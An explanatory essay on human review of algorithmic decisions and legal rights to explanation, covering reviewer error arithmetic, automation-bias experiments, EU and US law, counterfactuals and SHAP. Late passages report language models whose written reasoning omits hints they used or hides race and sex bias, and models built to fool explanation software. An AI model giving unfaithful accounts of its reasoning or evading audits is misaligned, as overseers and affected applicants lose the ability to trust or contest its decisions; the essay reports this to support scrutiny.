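A reviewer would probably have to call the loan applicant as well as read the credit file to discover that a missed payment in the file belongs to somebody else. So she needs information the software didn't use, and time to look for it. She also needs the competence to judge what she finds, and the authority to approve the loan without risking her job if the borrower later defaults.

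*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from earlier research. An overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly. It is hard to stay motivated when checking a machine's work all day. In four workshops, the researchers gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The researchers analysed what people said about the work, so the workshops are better evidence about motivation than about accuracy.

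A well-known case of human review in name only involves the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and that company doctors then rejected these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

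Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and that the check comes after treatment, so nobody is denied it. But a patient can still get the bill, and Cigna's reply doesn't show that a doctor considered the claim.

### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's unusual decision to mention this bias by name. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For the high-risk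 uses listed in the Act, these duties start in December 2027.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or the share of errors that overseers should catch. A deployer could train its staff and give them a button to overrule the software, and their review could still correct almost no errors.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, sets stricter rules for people who work through apps. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. A platform therefore couldn't suspend drivers automatically and review the cases later, as Uber did before the Dutch regulator fined it. Platforms must also employ enough competent, trained staff with the authority to override the software. They may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this job, which matters because reviewers who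 fear being fired have little real authority to overrule the software.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers that use software in decisions about discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely "solely" on the software's output. If it relies "primarily" on the output, a person must review the output along with other relevant information. An earlier bill, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in 2025, drew the same distinction and gave managers' evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews as examples of such information.

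Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for being slow. A manager who simply approves the recommendation relies on it solely. If she also checks the shift records, she may find that the worker's scanner was broken for two days. The software may still be her main reason for looking at the worker, so she relies on it primarily. The law requires her to look for this kind of evidence. The Californian test is weak against an employer that adds a personnel file to every case and never reads it. Officials would have to work out whether the manager considered the file, which is as hard as deciding whether human involvement was "meaningful" under Article 22.

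### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can correct the software's errors and can also introduce new ones. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Review then lowers the error rate by

e × c − (1 − e) × r

If the result is negative, review makes matters worse. The table compares two reviewers who each check 1,000 decisions by software that is wrong 10% of the time. Both catch 30% of its errors.

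| | Reviewer who wrongly reverses 5% | Reviewer who wrongly reverses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 30 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 45 | 9 |
| Errors after review | 115 | 79 |
| Error rate after review | 11.5% | 7.9% |

The first reviewer adds more errors than she corrects, although she is six times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. There are nine correct decisions for every wrong one, so this ratio would have to exceed nine for her review to reduce errors. In general, review reduces errors only if this ratio, c/r, is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the error rate before review. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio must exceed 99, so a reviewer who improves the results of poor software can still make those of good software worse.

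Review is most useful when the software is usually wrong. In the earlier fraud example, 4,950 of the 5,850 flags, or about 85%, were for honest people. The first reviewer would clear 1,485 of them and wrongly clear only 45 of the 900 people committing fraud. An agency with few reviewers should therefore assign them to flagged cases, although they would then never find the frauds that the software missed.

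The formula counts every error equally, which is often wrong. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals of a benefit. The first reviewer gives the benefit to 30 people who are owed it and 45 who aren't. A government that thinks a wrongful refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment should keep her.

The values of c and r also depend on the kind of error, and c is close to zero for a mistake in a record that the reviewer and the software both rely on.

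### What experiments with reviewers have found

Automation bias lowers c because it leads people to accept wrong output. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

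People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. After seeing software make an error, they discount its advice even when it is still more accurate than they are. This raises r, because they overrule more correct decisions. A training course that only warns reviewers about automation bias might have the same effect.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how risk scores affect people with no special training. *Disparate Interactions* (2019) reports an experiment with 554 participants, in which those who saw a defendant's score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes* (2021) reports a second experiment, in which 2,140 people made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home-improvement loans. The scores made participants more sensitive to risk in the pretrial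 cases, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%, and more cautious in the loan cases, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. A score can therefore improve someone's forecasts and still distort their decisions. Judges and loan officers may react differently, since they weigh such risks every day.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from an experiment with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a randomly selected group of arrestees, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment on whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. About 25% of people had to post cash bail in both groups.

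The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. The researchers could tell this without knowing how everyone who had to post bail would have behaved if released. Because the selection was random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well. If the judge releases ten fewer of these people in one group, ten more of them must have had to post cash bail. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in each.

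The trial's results are disappointing for decision support but more encouraging for human review. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, and following the recommendations automatically would have led to unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge's decisions did. There was generally no clear difference in the share of people wrongly released. Any harsher rule produces more false positives, so part of the problem may be where the county set its thresholds. When the outcome was missing court, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive. The researchers also tried Llama 3, an openly available language model, as a substitute, and it too was harsher than the judge.

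These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases in a single county. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and others, also found little overall effect on the judge. But it found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter with men rated as risky.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would prevent discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which they could return money lent to them. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. "Fair" models ignored sex and nationality, while "generic" models used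 both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, one had the fair version and one had the generic version. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair version and the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. On their own, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic version, their choices became biased against women. A warning of the kind the AI Act relies on evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

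The professionals also often departed from the software's recommendations. Even when it clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. In terms of the formula, they reversed many good recommendations while still letting discriminatory ones affect the outcome. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the software.

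The payments were only a few euros, and the researchers rated the generic models as more accurate, at about 92% against 85% in both jobs, so following those models was partly a sensible way to earn money. But real employers and banks can face the same temptation, so the experiment is a fair reason to doubt that a reviewer will stop discrimination that seems profitable.

**A selective American university** hosted the largest of these experiments during the 2022 admissions cycle. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) scored 19,545 applications with two models that were about equally accurate and differed only in the years of their training data. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one of each applicant's two scores, chosen at random. If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants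 should have done noticeably better when the higher one was shown.

The higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be random variation, and the data rule out an effect much larger than one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest influence that would matter to the people affected.

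The officers also had essays and references to read, and the university presented the score as a rough signal, without a recommendation or cutoff. They may have weighed the score sensibly or mostly ignored it; the experiment doesn't show which. It also didn't test whether they could recognise a wrong score. It does show that experienced people with plenty of other information don't necessarily defer to software.

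The same researchers survey studies of working systems, which have mixed results. Staff at an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. In a related study, staff judgment reduced the gap between the shares of Black and White children selected for investigation from 20% with the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges were more likely to override a recommended default and impose harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes from the available research that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

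The hotline staff had the caller's account of the child as well as the score. This may explain why they did better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who saw only the six facts about each applicant that the software's designers had chosen.

### Does a reviewer make a flawed system acceptable?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies require. Worse, he thinks the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by saying that an official has the final word, and then adopt the tool unchanged. The Loomis ruling followed this pattern by letting judges consult COMPAS as long as the score wasn't decisive.

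Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, shares part of his concern, warning that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability (EDPS 2025).

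Green's argument is strong against policies that assume review works, but weaker as a case for removing reviewers, because the judge in Dane County prevented unnecessary bail orders. Several designs aim to make review more than a formality, though researchers have tested some more thoroughly than others.

**Judging before seeing the score** has been tested in the laboratory. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) gave 199 people AI advice on making meals healthier. People relied less on wrong advice when the design forced them to think, for example by asking for their own answer first, than when the advice was simply explained. They liked the designs that forced them to think least. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether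 it was right or wrong. Judging first can therefore raise both c and r, so by the formula it may not reduce errors overall.

**Planted test errors** come from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The method addresses people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Someone who checks software that is nearly always right is in a similar position. Planted errors keep reviewers alert and give a rough estimate of c, the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%. There seems to be no published trial of this method in reviews of loans, benefits or dismissals. A deployer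 that tried it would have to remove the planted cases before they affected anyone.

**Workload limits** also seem to be untested in controlled trials. A limit of 12 cases an hour would guarantee five minutes for each and prevent reviews like Cigna's. But extra time helps little if the reviewer has nothing new to read, as in Robodebt's manual step.

**Published overrule rates** would expose a reviewer who never disagrees with the software, but a higher rate isn't necessarily better. In the table above, the harmful reviewer overrules 7.5% of decisions and the useful one only 3.9%. A deployer would also need someone independent to re-examine a sample of the decisions, including those the reviewer left unchanged. No trial seems to have shown that publishing the rate improves review.

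Researchers argue in The Parliament Magazine that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Mandatory tests are a sensible answer to Green's argument. A deployer that counts human review as a safeguard should have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add, with its usual staff working at their usual pace.

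Even a good test of individual reviewers would miss some problems. A loan officer who sees 20 files a day can't tell that the software refuses one group more often than another. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore propose several layers of oversight. One person may correct individual outputs while others watch for patterns over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. The Dutch tax office needed people watching for patterns, because no official reading one family's file could have seen that the risk model was singling out foreign parents.

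### The reviewer who takes the blame

A person whose name is on a decision is easy to blame when it turns out to be wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison the operator protects the system and the company behind it by taking the blame.

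One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made mistakes they did not recover from. Public accounts emphasised those mistakes. Elish points out that automation had also left the pilots with little practice flying by hand, then suddenly returned control to them in an emergency.

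Office reviewers can end up in the same position. The bank's clerk signs every refusal, so a complaint will lead to her, although other people chose the data and the threshold and decided how many files she must handle. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The employer benefits from the clerk's signature, which helps it argue that a person made the decision and also gives it somebody to blame.

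Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. A doctor who rejects thousands of claims without opening a file knows that she hasn't read them. But the company that designs and pays for such a process has much more power to change it than she does.

The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this problem by protecting reviewers from punishment for overruling the software. It gives less protection to a reviewer who approves a wrongful suspension because she has only ten seconds for each case. Her best defence would be the platform's duty to employ enough reviewers.

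## What people are told about a decision

Unless the bank tells the loan applicant that a missed payment counted against her, she has no reason to check whether the payment was really hers. A deployer can tell people three different things, and laws often require one without the others:

- notice that it uses software;
- a general account of how the software works; and
- the reasons for this particular decision.

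A simpler credit score shows the difference. Suppose the bank calculates

score = 600 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments

with income in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 640. (Here a higher score is better, unlike the chance of default in the earlier example.) The woman earns €30,000 and her file contains one missed payment, so she scores 600 + 60 − 40 = 620 and the bank refuses her. For notice, the bank could print a line on the application form about its use of software. For a general account, it could add that the score rises with income and falls with missed payments. She still wouldn't know that the bank believes she missed a payment. She would learn that only from the reasons for her own refusal.

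### Reason codes in American credit law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an American lender to give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text of the rule in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. Lenders usually choose standard phrases known as reason codes. The woman's letter would probably list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", both from the regulation's sample letter.

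The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and adds that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the application, so it can write "length of residence" without telling the woman that she had moved too recently. It also doesn't have to disclose the weights or the pass mark, so she would learn which facts counted against her but not that she was only 20 points short.

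The duty to give reasons also applies when a loan officer decides, and the reasons must be the factors the officer actually reviewed. A bank therefore can't avoid this duty by involving a person, although it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way.

The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. In an example with invented averages, the two methods rank the woman's reasons differently.

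| | Points from income | Points from missed payments | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 60 | −40 | 620 |
| Average of all applicants | 90 | −20 | 670 |
| Average of those who just passed | 64 | −24 | 640 |

She lost 30 points on income and 20 on missed payments compared with all applicants, so income is the main reason. Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost 4 on income and 16 on missed payments, which makes her missed payment the main reason. With only two factors, her letter would list both. But if the score used 20 factors and the bank listed four, the choice of comparison group could determine whether her letter mentioned the missed payment.

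She might still find the mistake through the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It requires a separate notice when negative information in a credit report contributed to a refusal, and the applicant then has 60 days to ask for more detail about that information, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. Under the CFPB's commentary, those factors can't replace the lender's own reasons, because the lender may have refused her for something that isn't in the credit score.

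The CFPB has withdrawn its advice on applying these rules to complex models. In a 2022 circular, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it told lenders that they could not excuse themselves because their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". Its 2023 guidance repeated that the duty applies whatever technology a lender uses. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) criticised that guidance as a sign of the agency's suspicion of AI. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both the circular and the 2023 guidance as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

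The withdrawal didn't change the regulation, which has no exception for lenders that don't understand their own models. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, and the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) don't concern the notice rule. But one of them makes the reasons lenders give less useful, because it removes the "effects test", under which an applicant could challenge a neutral-looking factor that excluded one group much more than another. An applicant may now learn that such a factor counted against her and have no claim under the regulation.

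### The smallest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the decision to come out the other way. The woman has two:

- with an income of €40,000, she would have scored 640 and got the loan;
- with no missed payment, she would have scored 660 and got the loan.

She can, in principle, act on the explanation about income by earning more, but she can't undo a missed payment. If the missed payment was somebody else's, though, the explanation about missed payments is much more useful to her, because it shows that correcting her file would be enough.

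Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that deployers give such explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, even when the software only predominantly settles the outcome. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something and get a better result next time. Deployers would not have to reveal how the model works inside, which may involve millions of numbers that nobody could follow. To find the closest alternative, x′, to the applicant's real facts, x, their method solves

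min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the score she needs and d measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones. The squared term is large when the altered applicant still gets the wrong score. The software searches for the best x′ with a given λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points can produce several different counterfactuals.

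The result depends on how d compares unlike things, such as €10,000 of income and one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by its median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = sum over all facts k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

To get the MAD for income, the developer finds the median income, measures how far each applicant is from it and takes the median of those distances. Suppose the MAD is €8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising her income by €10,000 then counts as a change of 1.25 and removing the missed payment as a change of 1, so the bank would tell her about the missed payment. If the MAD for income were €12,000, the income change would count as only 0.83, and the bank would tell her about her income instead. If more than half of applicants had no missed payments, as seems likely at a real bank, the MAD for missed payments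 would be zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the developer would have to choose another scale.

Wachter and colleagues call their measure a sensible first choice that developers should refine for each task. They tested it on a small neural network, with 941 adjustable weights, that predicted first-year grades at American law schools from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With a cruder distance measure, her explanation was that she would have had an average prediction if she had been White with a grade average of 5.3, which is above the usual American maximum of 4. With the MAD version, she would have needed to be White with an exam score of 33.5. Changing the distance measure, without changing the model, had replaced an impossible grade with an achievable exam score. Both explanations showed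 that the model used race, which a list of reasons such as "exam score" might have hidden.

The method treats each fact as if it could change alone. But if the woman takes a better-paid job to raise her income, she will also have been with her employer for less time, which may lower a real credit score. The explanation also applies only to the current model. By the time she earns €40,000, the bank may have raised the pass mark.

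### How much each fact counted

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a score among the facts that went into it. A widely used method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant to compare with.
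2. Replace the reference applicant's facts with the real applicant's, one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the facts.
4. Average the changes for each fact.

Suppose the reference applicant earns €45,000, has no missed payments and scores 690. The woman scores 620, which is 70 points lower. Her income accounts for 30 of those points and her missed payment for 40, regardless of which one the software replaces first.

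The order matters when the facts interact. Suppose the bank takes another 20 points from anyone who has a missed payment and earns less than €35,000, which lowers the woman's score to 600.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income replaced first | −30 | −60 |
| Missed payment replaced first | −50 | −40 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | −40 | −50 |

The averages add up to the full 90-point difference between her and the reference applicant. Twenty facts can be put in more than two billion billion orders, so software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts. It also usually compares the applicant with many others instead of one. For the bank's original formula, a comparison with all applicants would give 30 points for income and 20 for the missed payment, the same as the CFPB's version of that comparison.

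SHAP values don't show the woman what to do next. She learns that her income lowered her score by 40 points, but not how much more she would have to earn.

### The dispute over European law

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to reasons. Articles 13 to 15 require a deployer that makes a solely automated decision to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which isn't binding. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR created no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles replied that information isn't meaningful unless it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. In practice, they disagreed about whether the woman could demand the reasons for her own refusal or only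 a general account of the scoring system.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the argument. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested she was very creditworthy, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered Dun & Bradstreet's answer sufficient. CK sued again, and the case went to the EU court.

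The judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, even if its model is complicated. It can't just send a mathematical formula or a description of every step, because most people couldn't use either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it gave her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

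Austrian law had generally denied people access to their personal data when granting it would reveal a trade secret. The judges rejected that blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The ruling applies only to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, and it gives CK no sure way to check that an explanation is true. A court-appointed expert had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each fact and a list of other scores calculated in the same way, so that she could verify the result. The EU court's approach makes explanations understandable to more people, but fewer people can test them. The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian one, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month.

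### The Dutch regulator's draft

On 21 April 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published draft guidance on what such explanations should contain. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. Before making a decision, a deployer should give everyone a general explanation, including the types of data it may use and their overall weight. After the decision, anyone who asks should receive a specific explanation of their own case, with the personal data used, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how these led to the decision. The draft recommends starting with a short summary and offering more detail to those who want it. It also warns against vague words such as "may" and "possibly", citing an Amsterdam court.

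A deployer may withhold details to protect a trade secret or stop people gaming the system, but it must identify a concrete risk and tell the person that it has left something out. This seems right because the risk varies. Telling loan applicants that income counts does little harm, but fraudsters who know exactly which transactions trigger a check could avoid it.

The draft is strictest about complex models. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the regulator accepts SHAP and counterfactuals as useful but says deployers may need to supplement them. It believes no existing technique adequately explains a decision made by the most opaque models. Deployers must therefore work out whether they can explain a model before they use it. If the final version keeps this position, it would in effect rule out the most opaque models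 for solely automated decisions with significant effects.

Wachter and colleagues had warned that requiring companies to explain a model's internal logic could prohibit many standard methods, and they offered counterfactuals as a way to avoid this. The EU court's remark about changing the data gives their approach some support. But the Dutch regulator has a good reason for wanting more, because the woman could learn from a counterfactual that a higher income would have been enough, but not whether the bank had weighed her income sensibly. The regulator planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

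### Article 86 and Australia's notice duty

Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills the gap left by Article 22. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and applies even if a person made the final decision using the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If other EU law already provides the same right, that law applies instead.

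It isn't clear when people can start using Article 86. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no credit score counts as high-risk before December 2027. A cautious applicant would rely on the GDPR until then.

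Australia's new rule is much weaker. From 10 December 2026, under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, organisations must say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They must list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, but they don't have to tell a person that software decided her case, or why. The rule covers simple programs as well as AI, so it would have applied to Robodebt. But a privacy policy that mentioned comparing income records would not have shown anyone that the department had divided a year's wages by 26.

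### A secret formula in sentencing

In 2013 the police arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. The judge had a COMPAS report that rated Loomis a high risk, mentioned it in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the way it weighed its factors as a trade secret.

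In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he had seen the report and could check the facts in it, which came from his own answers and public records. The court also accepted that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies had questioned how the scores classify minority offenders.

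In terms of the loan example, Loomis could see the income, the missed payment and the result, but not the 2 or the 40. He could correct a wrong fact but not show how much it mattered. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a New York prisoner with this problem, Glenn Rodríguez. After the parole board turned him down, he found what he believed was a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment, but he couldn't find out how much it had raised his score.

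The warnings are a poor substitute for the formula's weights, because a judge who knows that a formula is secret still can't tell whether to trust it less in a particular case. The Wisconsin judges had the same difficulty, and one of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem. The EU court's procedure for trade secrets would at least have let a judge see the formula.

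### Explanations that mislead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that deployers should use models people can understand in the first place. Many explanation methods fit a simple model to the outputs of a complex one. If the simple model's outputs always matched, the complex model would be unnecessary. If they match 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong for hers.

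Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a short list of rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences. It predicted rearrest in the Broward County data about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant could read it in a minute and see which rule applied to him, though he might well object to a rule that depends on his sex. Her case for simple models is weaker for software that reads text or images, where they often perform much worse. For decisions based on a table of facts, such as most credit and bail decisions, a deployer that insists on an opaque model should have to show how much more accurate it is than a simple one.

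A dishonest developer can also deceive the explanation software. SHAP and similar methods test a model on artificial cases, which often differ slightly from real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models built to detect the difference. These models discriminated on real cases but used a harmless factor on artificial ones, so the explanations could hide the discrimination. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on explanations a company generates for its own model.

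Even an honest and accurate explanation can mislead someone. If the bank truthfully tells the woman only that an income of €40,000 would have been enough, she will probably look for a better job and never check her file. The bank may also prefer this explanation because it doesn't invite a complaint. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, which would help here if one of them concerned the missed payment.

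Language models add a different problem because they can write a fluent reason for any decision. The Dutch draft doesn't accept a model's own account as an explanation. In the regulator's example, reported by PPC Land, a model is asked for the square root of 9, answers 3, and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. That justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model reached it.

Experiments support the regulator's caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave several models realistic hiring tasks and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race or sex. The models'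 written reasoning gave no sign of this. These models are more than a year old and newer ones may disclose more, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from the text whether anything was left out. An employer could get more reliable evidence of what affected the decision by changing one fact in the application and running the model again several times.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

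In Finland, a lender's software refused a man a loan, and he asked why. According to PPC Land, he learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. That explanation gave him specific grounds for a discrimination complaint, which a reason such as "insufficient score" could hardly have done.

Experimental evidence is more mixed. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer to them. This is some reason to provide both, but participants only rated the process and had no loan at stake. A deployer could also use a reassuring explanation to discourage justified complaints.

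In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people spot discrimination. Participants could recognise bias when the explanation showed that a model used a protected trait directly. When the model used another fact that stood in for the trait, they could recognise the bias only if the researchers also told them about the connection. The participants were using the software to make decisions, not challenging it, but an applicant would have even less chance of noticing. The Finnish borrower was lucky that the lender's model used sex and language openly. A patient passed over by the health-care software described earlier would have learned only that her past costs were low. She would have needed figures for Black and White patients to see the bias.

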